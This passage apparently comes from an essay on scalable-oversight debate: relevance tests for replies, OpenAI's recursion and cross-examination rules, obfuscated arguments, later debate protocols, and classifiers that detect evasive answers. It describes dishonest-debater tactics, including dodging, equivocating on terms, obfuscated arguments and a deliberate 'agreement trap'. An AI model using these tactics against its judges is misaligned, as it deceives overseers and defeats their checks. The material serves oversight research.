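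Alice could also concede P1, P3 or P5, since an attack on any of them would have been relevant. Bob has no relevant move because he's already winning.

The losing player can make irrelevant moves too. Suppose Alice attacks P5 by arguing that a ship is open at the top, whereas the bubble is sealed inside the ice (O6). That puts P1 out. Bob could defend the comparison with ships, but he drops it and attacks O4 again by arguing that a sealed empty bottle also pushes aside exactly its own weight when it floats (P7). P5 is still out, but P7 is in, so O4 is out and P1 is back in.

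If Alice now raises another objection to the ships, she is attacking P5, which is already out. Her objection is irrelevant because Bob no longer needs the ships, and P1 stays in. The objection may be true, it's about floating objects, and it answers something Bob said. A checker that looked for a shared subject, or only tested whether the objection addressed its target, would pass it. To change P1's status, Alice has to attack P7, P3 or P1 itself.

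### Two objections at once

The strict test rejects good replies when P1 faces two unanswered attacks. Suppose Alice attacks it with O2, about the extra water, and then immediately with O3, the claim that the level must fall because the cube gets lighter as the air escapes. Bob has a good answer to each. If he answers O2 first, by citing Archimedes' rule, O2 is out, but O3 is still in. P1 is therefore still out, and the test counts his answer as irrelevant. If he answers O3 first, O2 keeps P1 out in the same way. No single reply can pass the test, so a rule that required every reply to pass would leave Bob without a permitted reply.

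Prakken prevents this with a rule about turns. The player who is losing has the turn and keeps it until they take the lead. Alice takes the lead with O2, so the turn passes to Bob before she can play O3. O3 would have been irrelevant anyway, since P1 was already out. Each turn therefore consists of any number of concessions and at most one attack.

That rule suits debates in which the players can interrupt each other, but not parliamentary debate, Prakken's example, where speakers have to respond to everything in the previous speech. AI debates often have the same problem, because two objections can easily arrive together when both sides write at the same time, as in Carro and colleagues' debates.

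Prakken therefore offers a looser test, weak relevance, which depends on what he calls a winning part. A winning part is a portion of the debate that is enough to explain why the current winner is ahead. It starts with the opening move. For each of the winner's moves it contains, it also includes every attack on that move. For each of the loser's attacking moves it contains, it includes one attack on that move that is "in". A debate can have several winning parts, because the winner may have more than one such attack on the same move.

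A move is weakly relevant if it creates a new winning part for the speaker or removes one of the other player's. With O2 and O3 unanswered, Alice has two winning parts, P1 with O2 and P1 with O3. When Bob answers O2, he removes the first, so his answer is weakly relevant even though P1 is still out. When he then answers O3, he removes the second and is winning. Under the turn rule that goes with this test, Bob keeps the turn until he is winning. Alice may then interrupt him but doesn't have to.

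Weak relevance still excludes Alice's extra objection to the ships, because Bob's winning part includes P7 but not P5. But it allows repetition that the strict test excludes. If Bob had added the bottle after P5 while the ships argument was still undefeated, he would have created a second winning part, so the bottle would have counted as weakly relevant. Alice could likewise make twenty separate attacks on P1, each creating a new winning part, and Bob would have to answer all twenty to be winning again. Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid this feature of competitive debating, so a short debate that uses the weak test would probably also need a limit on the number of attacks.

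### Replying to the first claim or the latest one

Parsons, McBurney and colleagues (2007), in *On the relevance of utterances in formal inter-agent dialogues*, compare three definitions of relevance. In their model every move is an argument, and they draw the debate as a graph in which each argument is a point and each attack is a link. A new move can be relevant in any of these ways:

- **R1:** it changes the status of the first argument.
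- **R2:** it connects to the first argument, directly or through other arguments.
- **R3:** it connects to the most recent argument.

R1 is close to Prakken's strict test. R3 is a narrow kind of local relevance, since it requires a debater to respond to what the opponent has just said.

After P5 in the ice-cube debate, Alice's reply satisfies all three definitions if she attacks P5. If she attacks P1, it satisfies R1 and R2 but not R3, because P5 was the latest argument. If Bob attacks O4 a second time, his reply satisfies only R2.

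Parsons and colleagues prove that every move that is R1-relevant or R3-relevant is also R2-relevant, but neither R1 nor R3 implies the other. A reply can satisfy R3 without R1 because, in their model, some arguments are stronger than others. If Alice attacks Bob's latest argument with a weaker one, his argument survives and the status of the top argument doesn't change. The proofs assume that each move attacks at most one argument and that nobody puts forward an argument that an earlier one already attacks.

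The choice of rule also affects what the debaters get to say. If every move has to be R3-relevant, the debate forms a single chain. Suppose Alice has a weak objection to P1 and a strong one. She raises the weak one first, and Bob refutes it. She can now attack only his refutation, and if she can't, the debate ends with P1 standing, and she never gets to raise her strong objection. Recursion, the debate rule that makes one disputed subclaim the whole subject of the next round, carries a similar risk if a debater picks the wrong subclaim.

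If the rules instead allow every R2-relevant move and no others, the debate can't end until nobody has any connected argument left to make. The result then depends only on what the debaters know, not on the order in which they say it, so an observer who could inspect their knowledge could predict it. R1 falls in between. Parsons and colleagues show that an R1 debate will cover everything if no argument attacks a stronger one, the debaters finish each branch before they start another, and they branch only where a new attack still affects the first argument. Otherwise some arguments may go unsaid, though this doesn't always change the result. For example, if Bob can't answer O2, P1 is defeated whether or not Alice gets to state a second objection.

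The R2 result is attractive for AI debate because it describes a debate that nobody can win by presentation alone. However, it depends on each debater having a fixed stock of knowledge and enough turns to use it. A language model can nearly always produce another objection, and the judge has time for only a few. A developer therefore has to choose between focus and coverage. When turns are scarce, I think the case for R1 is stronger, as long as debaters can return to earlier claims.

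### What the labels leave out

All of this depends on debaters naming their targets honestly. Prakken points out that the argument "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" could count as relevant under his definition, which covers only the structure of the dialogue. Similarly, if Alice declares that her remark about Antarctica attacks P1 and nobody checks, P1 goes out and her change of subject passes the strict test.

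In Prakken's full system, a separate logic determines which arguments defeat which. That logic would reject the Antarctica reply if it contained the right rules about ice. No such logic exists for ordinary language, so the structural test still needs someone to judge whether a reply is relevant to its target, which was the difficulty with Walton's chains of argument. But the judge now has to consider only one link at a time, and the labels determine how that link affects the main question.

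A debater can also stall without mislabelling anything. A player may always attack a premise that the other player hasn't yet defended by asking why it holds, and the argument that uses the premise is then out until the other player answers. Alice can ask why the rule holds for ships, then question each premise of Bob's answer, and every question passes the strict test. Prakken acknowledges that a "filibustering" player can do this, and that players can lie or delay defeat by continuing to attack.

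For the same reason, the labels shouldn't determine the winner of a debate with a fixed number of turns. Under the strict rules, whoever makes the last attack is ahead at that moment, because nobody has answered it. Prakken proves that the labels match the underlying logic in finite dialogues without surrenders, but only if the players have made every counterargument that their stated premises allow, and real debaters will miss some. A move labelled "in" has survived the attacks so far but may still be false.

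The strict test can also block useful moves. Suppose Bob supports a premise with a false statement, Alice questions it, and he switches to better support without retracting the false statement. Alice then makes a new attack that relies on the old statement being false. Bob can show that her attack fails, but only by agreeing that the old statement was false, which contradicts what he said before. If the rules require consistency, he must first retract the old statement. But the retraction fails the test because it belongs to a line of argument that no longer affects P1. A debate designer should probably exempt retractions from the test so that honest debaters can correct old mistakes.

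Requiring each reply to name the claim it attacks also rules out questions that set a trap. In Prakken's example, a witness says that a suspect was at home with her on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether she is a student, then whether the day fell in the summer holiday, and finally whether all students are away in the summer. The early questions don't attack anything when he asks them, so he can't name a target without giving away his plan. Bob's question about whether the cube pushes aside more than its own weight is similar, since he has a follow-up ready for either answer.

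### Getting from free text to a graph

Once each move has a target, the rest of the game is easy to automate. In *Final review and report on formal argumentation system*, Amgoud, Bodenstaff and colleagues (2006) implemented Prakken's persuasion game in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The program tracks who may speak, what each player has committed to, and which replies are legal at each point.

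AI debaters write paragraphs, however, so a language model would first have to turn their text into moves. For each turn, it would have to decide:

- where one move ends and the next begins, since one paragraph can contain several arguments;
- whether each move is a claim, a question, an argument, a concession or a retraction;
- which earlier move it targets, if any;
- what premises the speaker left unstated;
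- whether the attack would defeat its target if its premises were true;
- whether the move only repeats an earlier one in new words.

These decisions can change which debater is ahead. Alice takes the lead if the model records the Antarctica reply as an attack on P1. If the model records no target for the reply, Bob's last question remains unanswered and Alice stays behind.

Missing a single link can also reverse the result of the whole debate. In the chain from P1 to P5, suppose the model misses the link between P5 and O4. O4 is then in, so P3 is out, O2 is in and P1 is out.

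In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) give some evidence about how consistently language models find such links. They had five models write 7,000 arguments on 50 motions. Some of the arguments came from 250 debates in which a model argued both sides over ten turns. Six other models then scored every ordered pair of arguments in a debate by how strongly one attacked the other. For most pairs of these judges, the scores had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.95.

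The judges agreed less about which attacks were strong. When Misra and colleagues kept only scores above 0.6 in a debate about breaking up technology monopolies, the six graphs were visibly different. Even before that cut, some judges gave a positive attack score to 95–98% of the pairs, and others to only 50–65%. Each ten-turn debate has about 20 arguments. If ten are on each side, only 200 of the 380 ordered pairs, or 53%, involve opponents, so the judges with the highest percentages must have found at least slight attacks between arguments on the same side. In/out labels require a definite yes or no for each link, and these judges were least consistent about that.

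Misra and colleagues avoid that choice by giving each argument a graded strength. With their default settings, the strength of an argument is:

(1 + 0.6 × combined strength of its defenders) ÷ (1 + combined strength of its attackers)

A defender is an argument that attacks one of the attackers, and the attack scores weight both sums. Rankings from this formula agreed across judges much better than rankings the judges produced directly from the text. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.34 to 0.62 for arguments the models wrote independently and from 0.31 to 0.63 for the ten-turn debates.

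The formula also gives a sensible result when P1 faces two attacks, although Misra and colleagues don't propose it as a test of relevance. If every attack has a score of 1, P1's strength is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33, while O2 and O3 are unanswered. When Bob answers O2, O2's strength falls to 0.5 and P1 gains a defender, so P1 rises to 1.6 ÷ 2.5, or 0.64. When he answers O3 as well, P1 reaches 1.1. A checker could measure a reply's relevance by how much it changes P1's strength. But redundant defences would also raise the score, and a claim that Alice had attacked and Bob had defended would end up stronger than an unattacked claim, which has a strength of 1.

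Agreement between judges doesn't show that the links are correct, since the judges could share the same mistakes. Misra and colleagues report that their scoring prompt recovers pairs of points and counterpoints that people wrote for a debating website, which is some evidence that the links are correct. But those people were trying to answer each other, and a debater who wants to evade a question would produce harder cases.

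*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) provides material that could help measure such errors. The researchers took debates in which each link between arguments was already labelled as support or attack. They removed the links, so that a model saw only a numbered list of arguments in order and had to infer the structure. A developer could compare the links a model finds with the original ones.

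Extracted graphs can also contain loops, which Prakken's trees never do because each reply targets an earlier move. *Rashomon Memory* (2026) describes a memory system in which language models with different perspectives criticise each other's answers to a query, and a labelling rule selects the survivors. Across four queries, the same three perspectives produced graphs with zero, two, three and six attacks. In the graph with six, each perspective attacks both of the others, so the rule has no unattacked perspective to start from and leaves all three undecided. The paper leaves open whether the models reliably follow the instructions for making attacks.

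It may be easier to have the debaters name their own targets. Alice would quote the sentence she was attacking, and a checker would only have to decide whether her reply, if true, would count against it. Bob could dispute the target she named if she cheated. Prakken mentions a system by Brewka in which the players can argue about whether a move is legal, with a referee present. Such disputes would use up turns, so Alice might name false targets just to make Bob use his words on objections, unless the referee counted each dispute against the allowance of whoever turned out to be wrong.

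## Debate rules that force an answer

Besides checking replies for relevance after debaters make them, a designer can write the rules of the debate so that dodging gains a debater nothing. A team at OpenAI tried this in the second half of 2019, after dishonest debaters had repeatedly gotten away with evasion in free-text debates.

In *Writeup*, their 2020 account of the project, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to paying a physicist based on how good her answers look to a layperson. They wanted rules that would let the layperson reward correct answers instead.

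Two people who understood physics debated each question, one honestly defending the correct answer and the other defending a clearly worse one. The questions, including the ice-cube puzzle, came from a book called *Thinking Physics* and needed little mathematics. The team aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, but the post gives no measured accuracy. They chose a high target because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, and because they could quickly see when a set of rules fell far short.

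### How dishonest debaters escaped in free text

At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and online workers, who tended to rush, judged the transcripts. The team then switched to better judges, who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

The dishonest debaters often ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or complained that they were too vague to answer. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater used 45 words to ask what "varying" meant, suggest one possible meaning, and add a new question.

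Some dishonest debaters took control earlier by choosing how to break the problem down. Each of their claims could then be true even though the argument as a whole led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters spent these debates attacking their opponents' framework, and they did worse than when they built the main argument themselves.

Beth Barnes, the project's lead author, said on a podcast with Filan (2021) that she thought judges needed more than careful reading to solve this problem. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a judge who doesn't understand the subject can't tell from close reading which accusation to pursue. But the physicists know which mistake is real, so her team let the debaters decide where to look.

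### Making one disputed claim the whole debate

The team's main remedy was recursion. Barnes and colleagues give these rules:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It contains two to four supporting claims and, together with the main claim, fits in 250 characters.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
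4. One challenged objection, together with the claim it attacks, becomes the subject of a new round.
5. The debate stops when it reaches a fixed depth or when no challenged objection remains. The judge decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the whole debate.

Suppose Alice argues that the water level falls because the bubble pushes aside extra water that the meltwater won't replace. Bob objects that a floating cube pushes aside exactly its own weight of water. If Alice concedes, her argument fails. If she challenges him, the next round is only about that objection. She can still bring up Antarctica, but it won't help her, because the judge now has to rule on how much water a floating cube pushes aside. With recursion, Bob only has to win this round, whereas in free text he had to convince the judge both that his question mattered and that Alice hadn't answered it.

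When the debaters write at the same time, neither can set the framework by going first. Both also have to build a case, so Alice can't spend the whole debate criticizing Bob's.

The judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so any claim that both accept counts as true, and a debater caught lying or misleading should lose. Judging this way is easier than weighing two long arguments, but Bob could win by catching Alice in an error that doesn't matter, such as one about the cube's exact weight. A commenter on the post thought a lot would depend on how much judges reward debaters for being right about irrelevant points, and predicted that a debater who was losing on a point would start arguing that it was irrelevant.

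Concessions are hard to interpret too. Under the rules, the judge should assume that a conceded objection was probably valid. But if Alice has a 10% chance of winning, she benefits from raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, and Bob may do better to concede a poor objection than to let it decide the whole debate. For this reason, Barnes and colleagues say they're pretty sure their instruction to judges is wrong.

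### Paying to choose the next claim

The 2020 rules didn't settle who picks the objection for the next round. In tests, the team let the dishonest debater pick, as a precaution. *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, considers choosing at random between the two debaters' proposals. But one debater can propose the same pointless question every time, so that the debate repeats itself and never reaches anything the judge can check.

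They fixed this by requiring a debater to give up a small part of their score to pick the next claim. After each round, both debaters say whether they're willing to do this. If neither is, the debate ends. If both are, one of them is chosen at random.

Suppose a debater loses 1 point for each choice and gains 10 for winning. If Bob needs four choices to reach Alice's mistake, he comes out 6 points ahead. If Alice makes four choices and Bob has made no mistake, she loses 4 points and the debate. The penalty therefore discourages a debater who has no mistake to find from asking irrelevant questions. Barnes explained to Filan that without it, Alice could keep steering towards some silly question that ends in a draw, and a method that mostly produces draws is useless for training. The penalty has to be small, though, because in a debate that takes twenty halvings to find the error, Bob would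 lose 20 points to gain 10.

Recursion alone also fails when an argument's claims are all true but don't support its conclusion. For example, Bob can't dispute Alice's remark that ice is less dense than water, only say that it doesn't support her answer. Barnes and Christiano therefore add one more question to each round: which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round? Bob can challenge the relevance of Alice's claims by making this question the subject of the next round, although the judge still has to decide whether he's right.

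### Changing the meaning of a word between rounds

Ambiguity became a serious problem once the team introduced recursion, because a judge focusing on the last round might not notice that a debater had used a word differently in an earlier one.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20, and Bob says there are eight. The next round concerns the numbers up to 10, where she claims five and he says four. Suppose she supports her figure by counting three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5, and if he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each list is correct on some reading of her words, but she has counted 5 twice.

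In a harder case from the physics debates, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The argument relies on two meanings of "the iceberg", which we can separate using the numbers from the ice-cube puzzle. Suppose the whole bubble is below the surface. Of the 92 cubic centimetres under water, 72 are ice and 20 are air. Once the air has gone, all 92 are ice. The displacement therefore rises by 20 if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but stays the same if it includes the bubble. The water would spill over only if the total displacement rose. If Bob objects that the displacement doesn't increase, the debater can claim to have meant the ice alone, and if he objects that the water won't spill, the debater can claim to have meant the whole iceberg.

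Bob can point out the switch, but he has to do it in 250 characters for a judge who already finds displacement confusing. This didn't work reliably in practice. The judge also can't rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters will be ambiguous too.

### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

Barnes first considered making debaters list, before the debate, every claim they might need. She told Filan that this was hopeless because the opponent could take the argument in too many directions. Cross-examination has much the same effect without the list.

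Instead of making an argument, Bob can pick anything Alice wrote earlier and ask about it in up to 200 characters. The system copies Alice as she was just after writing the passage. The copy answers without seeing what has happened since or which part of her argument Bob means to attack. He can put the question to perhaps ten copies, which can't communicate with each other, and show the judge whichever answer he likes. This happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

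In the primes example, Bob asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and =. The copy replies that it means more than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so Bob disputes the count of two and wins. If the copy had included 5, Alice's two ranges would have overlapped, and Bob would have disputed the step from her two counts to her total.

Alice could answer at random to try to keep both meanings available. But if each copy is equally likely to give either meaning, the chance that ten copies all agree is 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%, so Bob will almost certainly have two contradictory answers to quote.

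In the mathematical version of debate, Barnes and colleagues prove that cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power and assumes that Bob can predict Alice's answers, because the two are copies of one model. The practical evidence is thinner. The post says cross-examination "seems to help" and looked promising in several examples, but doesn't give success rates with and without it.

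### Can Alice win by refusing to commit herself?

Cross-examination catches inconsistent answers, but Alice might not give a definite answer. For example, Bob might ask an earlier copy of her whether the floating cube pushes aside more than its own weight of water, and the copy might say that the question is badly framed and has no true or false answer.

Barnes and colleagues argue that this won't help Alice win, because she has to make specific claims at some point. If she refuses to affirm a claim when Bob asks about it, he can quote her refusal when she tries to use that claim later. Alice needs the extra water to explain why the level falls, so she gives up her argument if she refuses to say that there is any.

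This seems right as far as it goes, and the penalty targets the right refusals. An honest debater sometimes has to refuse a question too, as Bob did when Alice asked what fills the bubble's extra space. She can quote his refusal as often as she likes without weakening his case, because it never depended on there being any extra space. A rule that penalised every refusal would treat his the same as a dishonest debater's.

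The argument has some gaps. Alice may bring the claim back in other words, for example by saying that "the bubble props the water level up." Bob then has to show that this is the claim she wouldn't affirm, and the judge has to agree. The copy may also give partly definite answers, with enough qualifications that no two quite contradict each other. And the argument applies only to a debater who needs to build a case, so if Alice is content with a draw, she can stay vague throughout. The team lists forced draws among its concerns and says that cross-examination might create new ways to get them.

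Barnes and colleagues hope that when a copy refuses to answer, Bob can rephrase his question to meet its objections, then quote its next refusal as evidence of bad faith. But each attempt uses up some of his space, and the judge has to tell evasion from a fair correction of a bad question. Barnes and colleagues think some dishonest strategy might still beat cross-examination, "likely involving some amount of evasion and inconsistency."

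Cross-examination can also hurt the honest debater. Since nobody can copy a person, the team suggested an untested version for humans in which a teammate who left the room early plays the earlier copy. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his story, his teammate answers the same question from Bob's notes. Alice's teammate then sees both answers, and if that teammate correctly guesses which one came from Bob's teammate, Alice's team wins the debate. Commenters noticed that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with a less than even chance of winning should make the accusation even if it doesn't believe it.

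One commenter proposed asking a yes-or-no question instead, with Alice winning if the two answers differ, but then noticed that Alice could ask something so abstruse and irrelevant to the debate that two honest people might well disagree about it, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Copies of a model would probably agree more often than two people, but Alice can choose the worst of ten answers. If an honest copy gives an odd answer 5% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will be odd. A contradiction should therefore count against Bob only if it concerns something his case depends on, so the judge also has to check whether the question is relevant.

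### When every answer is relevant and nobody can find the mistake

By the end of 2020, the team thought their rules dealt with evasiveness and ambiguity, but they had encountered obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find even if both answer every question directly.

Barnes and Christiano give an example with RSA-2048, a very large number whose two prime factors are extremely hard to find. Alice claims that it has no prime factors. She picks a number X and says that there is no factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, since quick tests show that the number isn't prime. But to say which one, he would need to know something about where the factors are. If he could always tell, he could find them by repeatedly halving the search range. Cross-examination doesn't help, because Alice doesn't know where the factors are either.

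They don't think this example would fool anyone in practice, since a judge could learn that testing for primes is easy and finding factors is hard. The general method is more worrying. To defend a false answer, Alice looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends each of those two claims in the same way. In their worked example from formal logic, two rounds produce four claims, exactly one of which is false. Ten rounds would produce 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and Bob would have to guess which one.

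Barnes ran into a natural version of this while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side appealed to Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because the honest side could show that it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the flaw.

A judge can't reject every long argument in which many steps all have to hold, because honest arguments can take that form too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics as trees of subclaims. With less than half of each tree expanded, there were already 20 to 30 subclaims, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a subclaim to favour the honest side.

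It isn't clear how common obfuscated arguments are. The team believed they could build one for every one of their physics questions, but when a commenter asked whether they had shown these arguments to other experts, they said they hadn't done so systematically. Barnes told Filan that they hadn't firmly established the claim in a way that should convince other people. In free-text debates, dishonest debaters needed obfuscated arguments less because it was easier to be evasive or ambiguous. Rules that force a direct answer may therefore make obfuscation more attractive.

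### Protocols that fix the form of each reply

Later theoretical work restricts what a debater may say. The simplest protocol with cross-examination in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows the debaters only two moves. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge then checks only that step.

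Bob can't dodge, because his whole reply is the number of a step, which takes about 20 bits for an argument of a million steps. If he picks a sound step, the judge finds nothing wrong and he loses. Alice can't dodge either, because she has already written down every step of her argument.

The protocol also avoids arguments about which steps are relevant to which. Before the debate, both sides have a procedure for answering the question, and it determines which earlier steps each new step uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call these the "relevant" steps, and the judge needs to see only these. A computer can look up these links, whereas under Walton's test, people have to reconstruct the missing links between a remark and the issue.

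They extend the idea to steps that need human judgement. In their example, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and it must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed. If Bob objects, a group of people judge that one study. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

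"Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs little more computing than it takes to solve the problem, and that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. In the original theory, an honest debater might have needed an impossible amount of computing to win. The guarantee for uncertain judgements requires that small changes in people's answers don't add up to a large change in the result. More precisely, if the probability of each judgement shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K times that amount, for some fixed K. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, so the judge can repeat the debate and take the majority result.

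The number of judgements is fixed, but it can be enormous. The written protocol requires 192 × d² × log 100 samples, where d is 150 × K. Even with K equal to 1, that's about 20 million judgements of the disputed step if we take the natural logarithm. Constants in proofs are often much larger than they need to be, and a later computer-checked version uses different ones.

More fundamentally, the protocol only covers arguments that the debaters can write out in full and that people could in principle check from start to finish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle longer arguments, where obfuscation is again a problem.

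The same three researchers took up that problem in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. The prover splits a claim into subclaims. The estimator has to give a probability for each one, so it can't reply "I don't understand the question." The prover then picks one estimate and says whether it's too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

The estimator can respond to an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw. If one of many subclaims is false and neither side can identify it, the estimator can assign each subclaim a slightly lower probability. The prover can't gain by challenging one of these estimates unless it has information about that particular subclaim. Honest debaters then need about as much computing as their opponents.

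This result depends on a stability assumption. Roughly, the right answer must have a supporting argument whose conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates change slightly. Many long arguments lack this stability. If a conclusion needs 100 independent steps to hold, and each has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90% chance. At 99% per step, its chance is 37%. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, with their many subclaims and differences of a few percentage points, look closer to this unstable kind. So prover-estimator debate solves the problem for some questions, but it's hard to say in advance which ones.

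### Asking the debaters to resolve their disagreement

All of these rules assume that the debaters are trying to beat each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that drops this assumption. It starts with two models that have given different answers. In each turn, both models identify the crux (the premise, step or subquestion on which they disagree), and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model reads the discussion and answers the question.

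The crux, like the disputed claim in recursion, is meant to stop the two sides from talking past each other. But there is no penalty for choosing a bad crux, and nothing forces a model to address it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason in good faith, and say that a fundamentally dishonest model would threaten their protocol about as much as it would threaten debate.

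They tested it on 620 instances from three sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions, using only questions on which the two models disagreed and one was right. One pair consisted of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other of GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, acted as judges. These are their average accuracies:

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
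| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two separate explanations, with no interaction | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of model pair, judge and question set, and debate beat the separate explanations in only 4. Debate did badly even by a low standard, since a coin toss between the two answers would score 50%. But Jiang and colleagues' version of debate includes neither recursion nor cross-examination, so the result is evidence about free-text debate, which had already failed at OpenAI.

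The gain depended on the judge. For GPT-4o and Claude, Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges, including the stronger GPT-4, by how well they did unaided. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, but did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the stronger ones. They suggest that a stronger judge can learn something from watching two models argue, while a weaker one does better checking a conclusion both models accept.

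It's doubtful that much checking took place. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini as judge accepted their answer 605 times out of 607, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether they had agreed on the right answer. Always trusting the better model of each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the protocol, although a judge wouldn't know which model was better. On the hardest question set, Claude was right 63.6% of the time before it talked to GPT-4o, but the judges scored only 38.6% and 37.5% after reading the discussion. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap".

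A dishonest model could set this trap deliberately by naming a harmless crux, conceding a few small points and waiting for the other model to agree. In a debate, Bob would have a reason to object.

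## Classifying answers as direct or evasive

Debate rules can let Bob object that Alice hasn't answered him, but someone still has to decide whether he's right. Researchers have built classifiers that judge whether politicians and company executives, who also have reasons to avoid questions, have answered them. SemEval's *CLARITY*, the web page of a 2026 contest in detecting political evasion, cites Peter Bull's finding that politicians gave clear replies to only 39–46% of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70–89% for people who weren't politicians.

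### Nine labels for an answer

SemEval is a yearly series of contests in which research teams build language software for the same task. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) organised the contest on evasion and describe it in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*. Each system takes a question and an answer, then assigns a broad label and a narrow one. The three broad labels are clear reply, which has only one interpretation; ambivalent reply, which looks like an answer but has several interpretations; and clear non-reply, in which the speaker openly withholds the information. These divide into nine narrow labels.

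Suppose Bob asks, "Does the floating cube push aside more than its own weight of water?" The table shows how Alice could answer to get each label. Its definitions are shortened versions of the ones Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim (2026) gave their language models in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6*.

| Broad label | Narrow label | What the speaker does | Alice's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | States the information requested | "Yes, because of the bubble." |
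| Ambivalent | Implicit | Gives the information without stating it | "Weigh the water it pushes aside and you'll get more than 92 grams." |
| Ambivalent | General | Is too vague | "It pushes aside a fair amount of water." |
| Ambivalent | Partial | Gives only one part of the information | "The ice on its own doesn't." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question | "Sea levels rise when land ice melts." |
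| Ambivalent | Deflection | Starts on topic, then makes a different point | "It does push water aside, but the real issue is where the air goes." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | Refuses | "I won't discuss weights yet." |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | Says they don't know | "I don't know how much it pushes aside." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means | "What do you mean by 'pushes aside'?" |

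Alice's explicit answer is false, but it still counts as a clear reply, which suits debate.

The ambivalent group is less convenient for a debate checker because it includes both implicit answers and dodges. Bob can attack an implicit answer because it commits Alice to something, but a dodge gives him nothing to attack. The checker therefore needs the narrow labels, or at least a different grouping of them. It would also need a label for proper refusals to answer a question as asked, such as Bob's denial that the bubble took up any extra space in the water.

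Interviewers often ask several things at once, so the dataset's creators had ChatGPT split such questions into single ones and had people check the results. Tran and Dinh (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, explain that each label then measures how well the speaker answered one specific question. For example, Bob might ask whether the cube pushes aside more than its own weight and where the air goes when the ice melts. Alice replies that the air goes into the room. Judged against both questions together, her reply is partial, which makes her sound half cooperative. After the split, she has explicitly answered the question about the air but dodged the one about weight, which the debate depends on.

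### The interviews and how far annotators agreed

The data consist of 3,756 question-answer pairs from 287 White House interview transcripts dated 2006 to 2023, according to *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). Teams could train on 3,448 pairs and test on the other 308, and the organisers kept a further 237 hidden for the final ranking. *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (2026) removed duplicates from the 3,756 pairs, which left only 2,061. The duplicates may arise because the parts of a split question share the same full answer, but they suggest that the data are less varied than their size implies.

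Three annotators independently labelled 317 of the pairs. Thomas and colleagues measure their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators reached 0.64 on the three broad labels and 0.48 on the nine narrow ones.

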